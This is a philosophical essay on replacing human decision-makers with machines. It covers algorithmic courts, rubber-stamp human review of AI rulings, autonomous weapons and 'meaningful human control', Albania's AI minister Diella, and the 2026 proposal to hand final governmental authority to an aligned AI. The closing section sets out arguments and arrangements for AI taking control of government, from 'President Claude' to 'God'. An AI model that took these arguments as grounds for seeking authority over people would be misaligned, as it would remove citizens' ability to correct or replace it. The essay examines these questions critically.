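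A human judge can apologise for a wrongful conviction, but that is not a good enough reason to accept twice as many of them. Suppose that out of 1,000 innocent defendants, the judge would convict 40 and the machine 20. With the machine, 20 fewer people would need an apology. A defendant who is willing to run the extra risk of a human judge should probably be free to, but imposing that risk on one who isn't is much harder to justify. A government that insisted on human judges for the sake of democratic equality would be sending more innocent people to prison so that other citizens could go on judging one another.

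Even so, the defendant might sensibly want a machine to establish the facts and a person to decide the sentence. These tasks would overlap, since courts often have to decide whether someone used reasonable force or took proper care, and those questions are partly moral. So far, American courts have done nearly the opposite, leaving the facts to people and using algorithms to help with bail and sentencing.

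### When the human only signs

Governments are more likely to keep a person to approve a machine's recommendations than to replace her outright. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan to use AI in disputes over unemployment benefits. An AI system would read the hearing transcript and the documents, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would sign the decision if she agreed with it and revise it if she didn't, in which case the department would investigate the discrepancy. The state aimed to cut the ruling process from three hours to five minutes.

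A referee can check in five minutes that a ruling makes sense, but she can hardly form her own view of the evidence in that time. The procedure also makes agreement easier than disagreement, since only disagreement leads to an investigation. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for further information.

The law is vague about how much a reviewer has to do. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* notes that Article 22 comes with no guidance on how to judge the quality of human review. The test in Britain's version is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and the text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, tells people to consider how far profiling determined the decision. The SCHUFA ruling is stricter about nominal review than the wording of Article 22 might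 suggest, because a score can count as the decision even if a bank employee formally makes the decision.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that rely on human oversight. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to algorithms and override them at the wrong times, so they don't reliably prevent mistakes. He also argued that requiring a human overseer makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use, and lets officials and vendors blame the overseer when the algorithm fails. Huq cites several studies in which probation officers and other professionals made risk assessments less accurate by adjusting them.

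A reviewer who always agrees with the machine changes nothing, and one who often disagrees may make the results worse. The instrumental case for having a reviewer is therefore weak, unless she is one of the few whose overrides improve on the algorithm. One could still hope that she preserves some of what defenders of human judges value.

A referee who signs a machine's rulings without thinking preserves very little of the value of a human decision. Suppose two agencies issue identical machine-written rulings, and at one of them a referee signs each ruling unread. A claimant has no reason to prefer that agency. The referee could in principle lose her own job and need benefits, so the roles are reversible, but she has not judged anyone. She also cannot explain the ruling, except by repeating what the machine wrote. The claimant may even be worse off, because the signature implies that a person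 considered the case when nobody did.

A referee who reads the draft, understands it and would defend it as her own view can answer for the ruling even though she did not write it, as judges do when they sign opinions their clerks have drafted. In the formula, P need not be zero just because the machine wrote every word. P depends on whether she would have refused to sign a ruling she thought wrong, and an agency could test this by occasionally giving her a draft with a deliberate mistake.

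A token role might still satisfy the referee, as it seems to satisfy some people who are deciding for themselves. But the role is supposed to protect the claimant, who gains nothing from the referee feeling involved.

Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a say. This would strengthen human control over the system as a whole, but it would not give any particular claimant a human decision.

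By Nevada's figures, a referee can review 36 drafts in the three hours it takes to produce one ruling in the old way. For the same amount of work, the state could let the machine decide most cases alone and have a person rule in the old way on one in 36, for claimants who ask. Huq would object that the claimants who ask will often not be the ones whose cases the machine got wrong. That objection is serious if human rulings are meant to catch mistakes. It matters much less if people are entitled to a decision from someone who can answer to them, because a claimant with a hopeless case is entitled to that too.

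## Weapons that choose their own targets

A claimant with a hopeless case may be entitled to a human decision even though no honest official would decide in her favour. An enemy soldier in wartime is in a similar position but has much more to lose. The laws of war allow the other side to kill him while he sleeps or retreats, so having a person decide may not improve his chances of survival. Many opponents of autonomous weapons think he still has a claim to a human decision.

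An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone activates it. Remotely piloted drones don't count, because a person still chooses each target. Navies already use machines that come close, such as the Phalanx gun, which finds and shoots at missiles approaching a warship. The moral dispute is mainly about weapons that select and attack people.

### Whether machines could fight more lawfully

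Combatants must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could eventually follow these rules better than soldiers do. A frightened soldier may shoot at a figure in a doorway before he knows who it is. A robot could wait, since losing it would cost only money. It would not act out of revenge, and it could combine information from more sensors than any person can follow. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report any crimes they committed.

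Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% admitted mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. Just over half of the soldiers (55%) and 40% of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

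These figures cover only human soldiers. For robots, Arkin had a prototype that he had tested in simulation. He expected robots to outperform soldiers first in narrow situations in wars between states, not in counterinsurgency, where fighters are hard to tell from civilians. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he supports a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards. But he also says that if robots did obey the law better than soldiers, there might be a moral imperative to use them.

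Suppose he is right about what robots could do. An army can fight a campaign with soldiers or with machines. Either would kill the same enemy fighters, but the soldiers would mistakenly kill 100 civilians and the machines 60 (the figures are invented).

Even then, the machines could reduce deaths in each conflict but increase the total, as Christof Heyns (2013) points out in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, written for the UN Human Rights Council. Governments that risk none of their own soldiers may go to war more readily, and in this example the machines would save no lives overall if wars became two thirds more frequent. Criminals could also hijack the machines. An instrumentalist can accept all these reasons for a ban, so to test her view we have to set them aside and ask what the army owes to the people it kills.

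### The dignity argument

Heyns grants that autonomous weapons might comply with the law and save lives on average. He then asks whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even when the targets are enemy fighters. On the view he sets out, some human must make that decision and accept responsibility for each life lost. He writes that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people.

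Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that humans have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless a person judges, in each case, that the force is legitimate. He thinks that how well a machine could make such decisions cannot settle whether it ought to make them, because human judgement is part of justice and not just a means to it. On his view, a killing that no person has judged legitimate is arbitrary, however accurate the machine.

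Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, is more concerned with the relationship between enemies. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even hostile treatment must be something one person could address to another. Two soldiers shooting at each other can recognise each other as human beings, but a machine cannot recognise its target that way. Sparrow sees a real ethical case for autonomous targeting in some settings, but thinks these weapons fail to express the respect enemies owe each other.

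The argument, in a form closest to Asaro's, has four premises and two conclusions:

1. Everyone has a dignity that others must respect, even when they may lawfully kill him.
2. Killing someone respects his dignity only if a person has considered the reasons for killing him and judged them good enough.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects and kills someone, no person has done this.
4. So killing someone with an autonomous weapon violates his dignity.
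5. Killing people in a way that violates their dignity is wrong even if every other way of fighting would kill more people.
6. So using autonomous weapons against people is wrong even if they would kill fewer.

Few people dispute the first premise, and the third is close to a definition, so the argument depends mainly on the second. Anyone who accepts it has already agreed that a machine acting alone cannot kill respectfully, which is what the argument was meant to prove. Lim (2019) objects in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, leaves open whether such weapons could meet a standard of basic respect. Without the fifth statement, the argument gives only a reason against the weapons, which saving 40 civilian lives might outweigh.

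The case for human judges supports the second premise less than one might expect. A defendant can ask a judge to reconsider, and a judge who was wrong can apologise. A man in a trench cannot plead with the pilot above him, or receive an apology if the pilot wrongly kills him.

A human attacker can still choose not to fire. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands, because the man was visibly a fellow creature. The shot was lawful, so a machine that used every lawful opportunity to fire would have taken it. Heyns worries that machines built to always meet the legal minimum would never do more than the law requires.

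But Orwell's mercy saved the man's life, which is a result, and an engineer could in principle program a robot to spare people in the man's condition. Someone who accepts the second premise has to say that the army still wrongs the fighters such a robot kills, because nobody who might have felt what Orwell felt considered them. This complaint makes sense, but armies do most of their killing from too far away for a soldier to notice such details about the people being killed.

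### Mines, shells and frightened soldiers

Jenkins and Purves (2016) reply to Sparrow that the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory. An artillery crew firing at a map reference 20 kilometres away shows its victims no more attention than a robot would. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after the soldier who laid it has died.

Heyns also condemns landmines, saying that machines' lack of morality and mortality was among the reasons for banning them. But elsewhere in his report he connects the ban with the rule against indiscriminate weapons, which is about results. The 1997 treaty also covers only anti-personnel mines, so states that joined it may still lay anti-vehicle mines, which kill a truck's crew just as unthinkingly. Concern for civilians therefore probably explains the ban better than concern for soldiers' dignity.

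Artillery is a harder case for the dignity argument because hardly anyone wants to ban it. A defender of the argument can say that a commander who orders shelling has considered the attack, even if he has not considered each person it would kill. But the same is true of a commander who releases an autonomous weapon over an enemy column for ten minutes. If the second premise is loose enough to permit ordinary shelling, it must therefore permit some autonomous weapons too. This looser reading is more plausible than one that condemns shelling, and it still rules out a weapon that roams a city for a week looking for people who match a profile.

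Soldiers also kill without deliberating, for example when their patrol is ambushed. Asaro replies that people make allowances for someone acting under stress, but should not treat the conduct they excuse as the standard. That is a fair answer for planned attacks, but it doesn't show that a man shot by a panicking conscript received any consideration that a robot would not have given him.

Arkin cites evidence that his opponents could use. In wartime interviews with 400 American soldiers, only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since questioned these figures. If they are roughly right, many enemy soldiers survived the Second World War because the soldiers facing them did not fire. Keeping humans in combat would then save some fighters' lives, though an army fighting Nazi Germany had good reason to want its soldiers to fire.

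### The civilians who would have lived

In the invented campaign, sending soldiers instead of machines kills 40 more civilians. If 10,000 civilians live in the area, each has a 1% chance of dying if soldiers fight and a 0.6% chance if machines do. Nearly all of them would presumably choose the machines and waive any claim to a human decision. Jenkins and Purves suggest that using autonomous weapons to reduce civilian deaths in this way is consistent with respect.

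The enemy fighters gain nothing from the machines' accuracy, so they have no reason to waive their own claim. But the army could satisfy that claim only by letting 40 civilians die in order to give more thought to killing the fighters.

Heyns writes that if letting machines decide whom to kill is wrong in principle, no level of technical competence could justify it. The formula V = R + wP cannot express that position with any value of w, because the position forbids trading participation for results at any rate. Many people accept a prohibition of this kind on torturing one prisoner to save several lives, so counting the civilians is not enough to refute the fifth statement. But torture does something terrible to the prisoner that he would otherwise escape, whereas the fighter dies either way. If being selected by a machine wrongs him further, that wrong seems too slight to justify 40 other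 deaths.

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, would object to the example. They argue that claims about more humane weapons often rest on an idealised picture of how armies would use them, and that systematic killing by machine dehumanises both its victims and the people who carry it out. As their moral restraint erodes, users may approve attacks they would once have refused. This is a serious reason to doubt that the machines would kill only 60 civilians, but it favours human soldiers because of their results rather than any intrinsic value in their participation.

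Opponents of autonomous weapons disagree about how much to rely on dignity. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2018) warns that the concept is ambiguous and that other weapons and technologies also compromise dignity, so she advises drawing on several kinds of objection. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, recommend putting dignity first. Their advice has a clear advantage, because objections about dignity, unlike those about accuracy, do not weaken as machines improve. But if the weapons became very accurate, dignity would have to support a ban almost alone, just when the ban would lead to the most civilian deaths, and it does not seem strong enough for that. Sharkey's approach is safer, particularly if it includes other objections that greater accuracy would not remove, such as the risk of more wars.

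### What meaningful human control requires

Much of the diplomacy concerns the phrase "meaningful human control", which still has no agreed definition. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) says the British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to preserve such control.

An off switch is not enough because, as Heyns notes, a supervisor may be unable to override a machine that decides in nanoseconds using information she cannot see. Asaro requires the person who approves an attack to have training, relevant information and enough time to deliberate, and to be accountable for the decision. He argues that someone who presses a button for each target on a fast-moving list may be no better than an automaton.

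Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a less direct kind of control, which does not obviously require a person to approve each shot. Liu and Xu trace it to a philosophical theory of moral responsibility. The process that leads to an attack must respond to the reasons for and against it, so a weapon that kept firing at surrendering soldiers would fail. The responsible agent must also own that process, so a weapon would fail if its commander could not honestly call its attacks his own.

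How much people have to do depends on why control matters:

| Reason for control | What people have to do | Would a perfectly reliable weapon make it unnecessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Test the weapon and limit where, when and what it attacks | Mostly |
| Accountability | Appoint a commander who understands the weapon and answers for its use | No, but the commander need not approve each attack |
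| Dignity | Have a person consider each attack on people | No |

Of the three reasons, only dignity requires a human to take part in the attack itself. The other two require human control, which a commander can exercise beforehand by setting limits. Dignity is not at stake when the target is an object such as a missile, which is owed no consideration. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, would allow full autonomy in some defensive systems that target objects, but when the targets are people, they give duties priority over outcomes.

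The United States has criticised the phrase as subjective and ambiguous. A 2012 Pentagon directive, which Heyns praised as a form of moratorium, instead required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgement". That wording is hardly clearer, and someone could still argue that the appropriate level for some weapons is very low.

### Where the UN talks stand

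States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. Its seventh review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The 128 member states decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those that opposed the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing law already covers the weapons.

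The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. According to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Switzerland, which chaired the meeting, called this a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. Stop Killer Robots published the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes some of the 98 as only open to negotiating one.

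Russia's position is easier to defend if only results matter, because the existing rules already forbid indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks with any weapon. Asaro thinks those rules also require a human decision, but he wants a treaty to make this explicit. A treaty that only limited where and how long a weapon could operate would make the weapon more predictable, but it would not give the people killed the human consideration he thinks they are due.

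The consensus rule could let the United States or Russia block a binding text in 2028 as well. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but it would bind only the states that joined. The United States and Russia joined neither of those earlier treaties.

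## Albania's AI minister and the value of self-government

Unlike the people courts and armies make decisions about, citizens in a democracy have a say in who governs them and how. A machine that took over government would end something citizens do for themselves. Albania seemed to take a step in that direction in September 2025, when it became the first country to name an AI system as a minister.

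### A minister on a screen

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on Albania's website for public services. The government counted 972,000 interactions with it by September. Prime Minister Edi Rama then announced that it would join his cabinet and oversee public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services such as roads and medicines. Companies compete for these contracts in tenders, which a corrupt official can rig by writing the requirements to suit one bidder. Tirana Times (2025) reported Rama's promise that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

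Diella's legal status as a minister is unclear. The decree naming the other ministers left it out, according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. The Albanian government's official cabinet list makes Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of a virtual ministry. When journalists asked whether this violated the constitution, President Bajram Begaj avoided calling Diella's role a ministerial post, as Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* reports. DW asks what happens to responsibility "when power has no human face", though on paper, at least, Rama is responsible.

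On 18 September Rama had the avatar address parliament from two large screens for three minutes. It said that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". Semini (2025) reports in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* that opposition members banged on their tables until the speaker cut the debate short, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. They believed Diella would help the government hide corruption, but did not explain how. Periskopi's *Berisha sends "Dielle" to Constitutional* reports that the Democratic Party, the main opposition party, announced it would challenge the decree in the Constitutional Court.

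Three months later, anti-corruption prosecutors moved against the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). The prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) adds that the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and that nobody had been indicted by August 2026.

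At that point the government had promised that people would be able to audit Diella's decisions, but it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. In November, Rama told a forum in Paris that he wanted AI to handle public procurement entirely, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. A week later the government introduced a centralised purchasing system in which AI will analyse risk, as Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports. Analysing risk is a much smaller role than awarding contracts, so people probably still decide who wins tenders.

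The real Diella has therefore taken very little participation away from anyone. The main worry is human control, because AKSHI answers to the prime minister, and whoever can alter the software could decide who gets the contracts. This objection is serious, but it concerns results and would disappear if the system were run honestly.

### What an honest Diella could not look up

If Diella did award every contract, honestly and well, ordinary citizens would lose no role, since they don't award contracts now. If bribery wastes a tenth of a €1 billion annual budget, keeping the human officials costs €100 million a year, and hardly anyone would pay that so officials could go on taking part. Even if the officials were equally honest, few voters would miss them.

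But awarding a contract also involves deciding what is worth having. Suppose two firms bid to build a bridge, and Diella gives each bid marks out of 100:

| Bid | Price | Speed | Total if price counts for 80% | Total if price counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap bridge | 90 | 50 | 82 | 70 |
| Quick bridge | 70 | 95 | 75 | 82.5 |

The cheap bridge wins if price makes up more than about 69% of the total mark. Diella could work out the marks from evidence about costs and building times, but no evidence about bridges can show how much a year's delay matters compared with money.

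In *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) is as willing as Tasioulas to leave medical diagnosis to an accurate machine. But he thinks immigration policy is different, and so is a quarrel between someone who wants to play music and a neighbour who wants quiet, because conflicts of values have no factual answer. He suggests that people could set the rules and let machines apply them, with hard cases coming back to people.

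That is a sensible way to run a tender, but the lack of a factual answer doesn't mean that people have to choose. If no weight for price is correct, a machine that picked 60% would not be making a mistake, and neither would someone who tossed a coin. Schneier's argument needs a further premise, that people should settle the values they live by, and an instrumentalist would want a reason to accept it.

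Diella could also ask people what they want. Suppose 60 townspeople slightly prefer the cheap bridge and 40 badly need the quick one. A majority vote would favour the cheap bridge, but weighing how much each person cares might favour the quick one. Choosing between these methods raises another conflict of values. If Diella also makes that choice, it decides whose wishes prevail, even though it consulted everyone.

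### Democracy as a tool

Some philosophers think political questions have better and worse answers, and that we should judge a government by how often it reaches the better ones. In "Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just" (2004), Richard Arneson argues that democracy is just only to the extent that it tends to produce just outcomes, judged by standards that don't depend on democracy. He can accept that democracy has usually done better than the alternatives and still think we should replace it if something else would do better.

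Arneson distinguishes power over oneself from power over others. A person who refuses medical treatment decides about her own body, but a person who votes for a tax helps decide what happens to other people's money. Parents have authority over their children because it is good for the children, not because parents are entitled to rule someone. Arneson thinks all political power needs a similar justification. If a machine would govern more justly, voters who insist on governing are claiming a power over their neighbours that they have no basic right to.

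In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan compares democracy to a hammer, which we should replace if a better one is available. He argues that people have a right to competent government, much as a defendant has a right to a jury that pays attention to the evidence. Most voters know little about politics, because learning more would take time and change nothing. Brennan therefore takes seriously the idea of epistocracy, a system in which better-informed citizens have more political power, for example through extra votes or a test for voters.

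He also denies that voting gives an individual much power to lose, and argues that a voter exercises more agency when she picks a restaurant. Suppose a million other people each vote by tossing a fair coin. One more vote then has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of deciding the election. If the coins favour one side 51% of the time, the chance is practically zero.

The calculation leaves out the million voters' collective power to remove a government. If a machine replaced elections, each voter would lose almost nothing individually, but together they would lose the power to choose who governs. Something similar could happen to a choir, where no single voice matters but replacing all the singers with a recording would end the singing. Brennan can reply that singing in a choir is harmless, while a badly informed electorate can start a war.

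His arguments also support rule by machines better than they support the epistocracy he had in mind. A citizen who fails a voting test learns that the state trusts his neighbour's judgement more than his, but if a machine governs, neither of them has a vote.

### Equals, superiors and masters

Several of the best-known defenders of democracy argue that its value lies in the relations between citizens, so if one citizen has no vote, it matters that their neighbour has none either. These writers oppose rule by a king or an expert elite for reasons besides bad results, but they had human rulers in mind.

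Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that a just society must treat its members as equals in a way they can all see. People disagree about what equal treatment requires, and everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour their own interests. If a committee of wise citizens imposed laws it sincerely believed were fair, its members would treat their own judgement as worth more than other people's. Christiano thinks giving everyone an equal say is the way to treat people publicly as equals while they go on disagreeing.

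If a machine made the decisions, no citizen's judgement would count for more than another's, since nobody would have a say. Citizens would be as equal as if they all had a vote. Christiano does not think equality is a reason to make everybody worse off, so he could still object that the machine deprives them all of something worth having. But that objection works only if having a say is good for some reason besides equality, which the instrumentalist denies.

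He offers two such reasons. Having a say in the laws helps people correct the biases of whoever writes them, and it helps people feel at home in a society that partly reflects their own judgement. An honest and impartial machine would mostly remove the first reason. The second could still apply, because people may find their country's laws alien whether a king or a machine wrote them. But permanent minorities in democracies can feel the same alienation, since they vote all their lives and never get the laws they want, so the second reason seems too weak to justify much injustice or waste.

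Niko Kolodny's argument may not apply to a machine. In his two-part article "Rule Over None" (2014) and his book *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people have a claim not to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy, as a servant stands beneath a lord. The servant has a complaint even if the lord is polite and never gives an unreasonable order. Democracy helps to answer that complaint by giving everyone an equal opportunity to influence the decisions they must all obey.

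A machine that is not a person is not anyone's social superior. By Kolodny's standard, rule by one might even improve on democracy, in which presidents and ministers have far more power than anyone else and need elections and limited terms to keep them from becoming superiors. Someone who cared only about rank could therefore welcome such a ruler. Kolodny's objection applies much better to the real Diella, because Rama and the agency under him are behind the avatar. It might also apply to a conscious AI like the Minds in Banks's novels, if such a being could hold a rank above people.

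Philip Pettit's republican theory applies to machines more directly. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes with him, because he can do as he likes only while the master allows it. Pettit calls this dependence on another's will domination, and he defines freedom as its absence. On this view, a person under a perfectly benevolent ruler is unfree even if her life goes exactly as it would in a free country.

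Whether a machine can dominate anyone depends on whether it has a will. A river that blocks someone's path does not dominate him. But in *Group Agency* (2011), Pettit and Christian List set a low bar for agency. Their introductory example is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright, which counts as an agent because it has a goal and acts on what it detects. An AI running a country would easily meet that standard.

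One could object that a kind master may become cruel, whereas engineers might build a machine whose aims could never change. Its subjects would be more like people living under a good constitution that nobody can amend. They would not depend on anyone's mood, but they would have no way to change the rules if they came to want something else. Many people would mind that even if the rules were excellent. Pettit's theory can explain why they would mind if the machine counts as a will that its subjects do not control, but it has trouble explaining this if the machine is just a mechanism.

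Pettit, however, asks for less than full participation. *On the People's Terms* (2012) argues that a state avoids dominating its citizens if they share equally in controlling it, through elections and chances to contest what it does. On this view, a machine could draft every law and award every contract without dominating anyone, as long as citizens could effectively overrule or replace it. The argument supports human control much more than human participation, though citizens would need to participate to some extent to exercise that control.

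Pettit argues that institutions that protect people from domination constitute their freedom rather than cause it as a separate effect, just as having certain antibodies constitutes a person's immunity to a disease. His comparison suggests that an instrumentalist, who may count freedom from domination as just another good result to include in R, is not quite right. In Moore's terms, citizens' control is part of the good and not a means to it, so no improvement in the machine's kindness could replace it.

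### Mill's good despot

In the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill attacks the old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. He points out that such a ruler would need accurate information about every part of the administration in every district. Mill thought it almost impossible for a man to gather all this, but it is the part of the job that an AI system might do best.

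He then supposes the impossible has happened and asks what the country would be like. He answers that it would have a ruler of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". Few people think hard about public questions if their thoughts will have no effect. People may keep up science or commerce, but their interests narrow to their private lives, and they stop caring about their country when they have nothing to do for it. Citizens who serve on juries or in parish offices, by contrast, have to weigh interests other than their own.

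The despot could try to avoid this by allowing a free press and local self-government. Mill replies that the public would then form opinions, some opposed to the despot's. If he gives way, he becomes something like a constitutional monarch. If he doesn't, he has taught people to think about politics only to ignore what they think. The same problem would arise with a machine that encouraged debate and then did what it had already calculated to be best.

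Mill's objection to despotism is largely about results. He counts the character of citizens among the things a government produces, and thinks despots produce bad character even when they build good roads. His other main argument, that people's interests are safe only when they can stand up for them, is also about results. If people were as energetic and public-spirited after a hundred years under an honest machine as they would be in any democracy, because they ran clubs and looked after their neighbours, his objection would lose most of its force.

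Mill would doubt that clubs are enough, because he thought people learned from having real responsibility. There is some evidence for this. *The Jury and Democracy* (2010), by John Gastil and colleagues, found that Americans who had seldom voted did so more often after deliberating on a criminal jury. Brennan thinks politics usually has the opposite effect, making people loyal to their own side and hostile to the other, like football hooligans. Even if Mill is right, making real decisions is only a means of education, and a better method might replace it.

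Mill comes closer to the intrinsic claim in *On Liberty* (1859), where he imagines machines in human form that build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers. He writes that it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the imperfect men and women of his day for these automatons, because it matters what people are like as well as what they do. But the loss he describes comes from replacing people. If the people stay and the automatons do the work, his objection again depends on what the people become.

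### Good government by foreigners

Mill did not apply his objection to everyone. He worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India, and he thought despotism legitimate for peoples he called barbarians if it improved them. In his view, self-government benefited peoples who were ready for it. This left the decision about who was ready to their rulers, who had an interest in the answer.

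Many people who lived under colonial rule rejected that bargain, even assuming the foreigners governed well. Kwame Nkrumah's party in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, campaigned for "self-government with danger" over "servitude in tranquillity". Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935, said he would prefer a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. Both men accepted worse results in exchange for self-government, which is more than an equal-results test requires. If they were right, w is large for the question of who governs a country.

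Colonial rule differs from rule by a machine in several ways. Colonial rule was seldom benevolent, so people had strong reasons to distrust their colonizers' promises of good government. It also humiliated them. In "What's Wrong with Colonialism" (2013), the Albanian-born philosopher Lea Ypi argues that colonialism is wrong because it creates a political association that denies one side equal and reciprocal terms. An honest machine that a country chose for itself would not belong to a ruling people or rank anyone below foreigners. Kolodny's theory explains much of the anger at colonial rule, but it would give people little reason to be angry at such a machine.

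Quezon's remark is also less of a defence of participation than it appears, because of the reason he gave for it. He went on to say that Filipinos could always change a Filipino government, however bad it might be. That is a reason to want control over whoever governs, so it would count only against a machine that people could not replace.

The comparison to colonial rule is stronger if the machine belongs to someone else. Semini reports that Albania developed Diella with Microsoft. If a small country relied on a foreign company's system for most of its public decisions, its citizens could have the same complaint as colonial subjects, even if the company never misused its position.

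Once these differences are set aside, the remaining complaint is that a people did not write its own laws. Historical cases that test this complaint separately are hard to find, because almost every nation that lost its self-government lost it to other people. Nkrumah and Quezon never had to say whether they would have objected to a ruler that was not a person.

### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

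Before he proposed a society of games that keeps the machines running, Danaher worried about what machines would do to politics. In "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016), he uses the word algocracy for government in which algorithms gather the information and increasingly make the decisions. His main concern is that citizens may be unable to understand these decisions or take a real part in them. If legitimate government requires such understanding and participation, algorithms could make decisions better but less legitimate.

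He builds on David Estlund's objection to rule by experts. Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that someone may know best without having any right to be in charge, because people can reasonably refuse to accept that person as the expert. A record of success could weaken that refusal where everyone agrees on what success is. Citizens could check whether Diella's bridges stood up and came in on budget, but it would be harder to check whether Diella had given speed the right weight, because those who wanted the cheap bridge would count the same record as a failure.

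Estlund's objection applies to a machine as well as to a committee of professors, but it depends on people disagreeing about the ruler's authority. If everyone came to accept the machine's authority after thinking it over, Estlund would have much less to object to, whereas Pettit would still ask whether they could take that authority back.

Danaher doubts that people can simply resist algocracy, since the systems are often useful. He also considers having people review the decisions, improving people's own minds, and pairing citizens with algorithms that work for them, but in 2016 he had reservations about all three. Human review, for example, risks becoming nominal, a problem courts and welfare offices already struggle with. Personal AI systems have improved a great deal since then, and one could now take a losing bidder through a long tender file and help him find grounds for an appeal.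 This could make Diella's decisions easier to understand, but neither the bidder nor the people who will use the bridge would have any say in the weights unless parliament or a local council kept the job of setting them.

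## The 2026 proposal to hand government to an aligned AI

Rama's plans for Diella covered only public procurement. In October 2026 the American essayist Scott Alexander argued in "Against Against Handover", a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that handing final authority to AI might serve people best if the AI was aligned with their interests. By late November the heads of several leading AI companies had joined the dispute.

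### What Alexander proposed

According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Alexander separates two views that critics tend to treat as one. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of Earth even if people suffer for it. Handoverists still put human interests first, but think aligned AIs may look after those interests better than people would. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

One could defend a handover by arguing that the state is a service provider and may be automated like any other. The comparison fits services such as passports and drainage, and few taxpayers would feel less free if a machine replaced the clerks who process their returns. It fits less well where the state decides what to provide and makes everyone pay for it. Customers can usually leave a provider they dislike, but citizens have to give the state new instructions, mostly by voting, and replacing voters with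 a machine is a bigger step than replacing clerks.

Parekh lists Alexander's five arrangements in order of how much control the AI has. Their names suggest roughly how each would work:

| Arrangement | What the name suggests |
|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | People govern, but the AI steps in to protect the constitution, as Turkey's army claimed to do when it overthrew elected governments |
| President Claude | An AI such as Anthropic's Claude runs the executive |
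| Parliament of Angels | Many benevolent AIs deliberate and make the laws |
| Night Watchman | A supreme AI prevents violence and leaves the rest to people |
| God | The AI arranges the world as it thinks best |

Giving an AI more control need not reduce human participation. A night watchman AI that only prevented violence could let people run their own schools, courts and hospitals, which would give them more to do than they would have under President Claude. But nobody could remove the watchman, as voters presumably could with a president.

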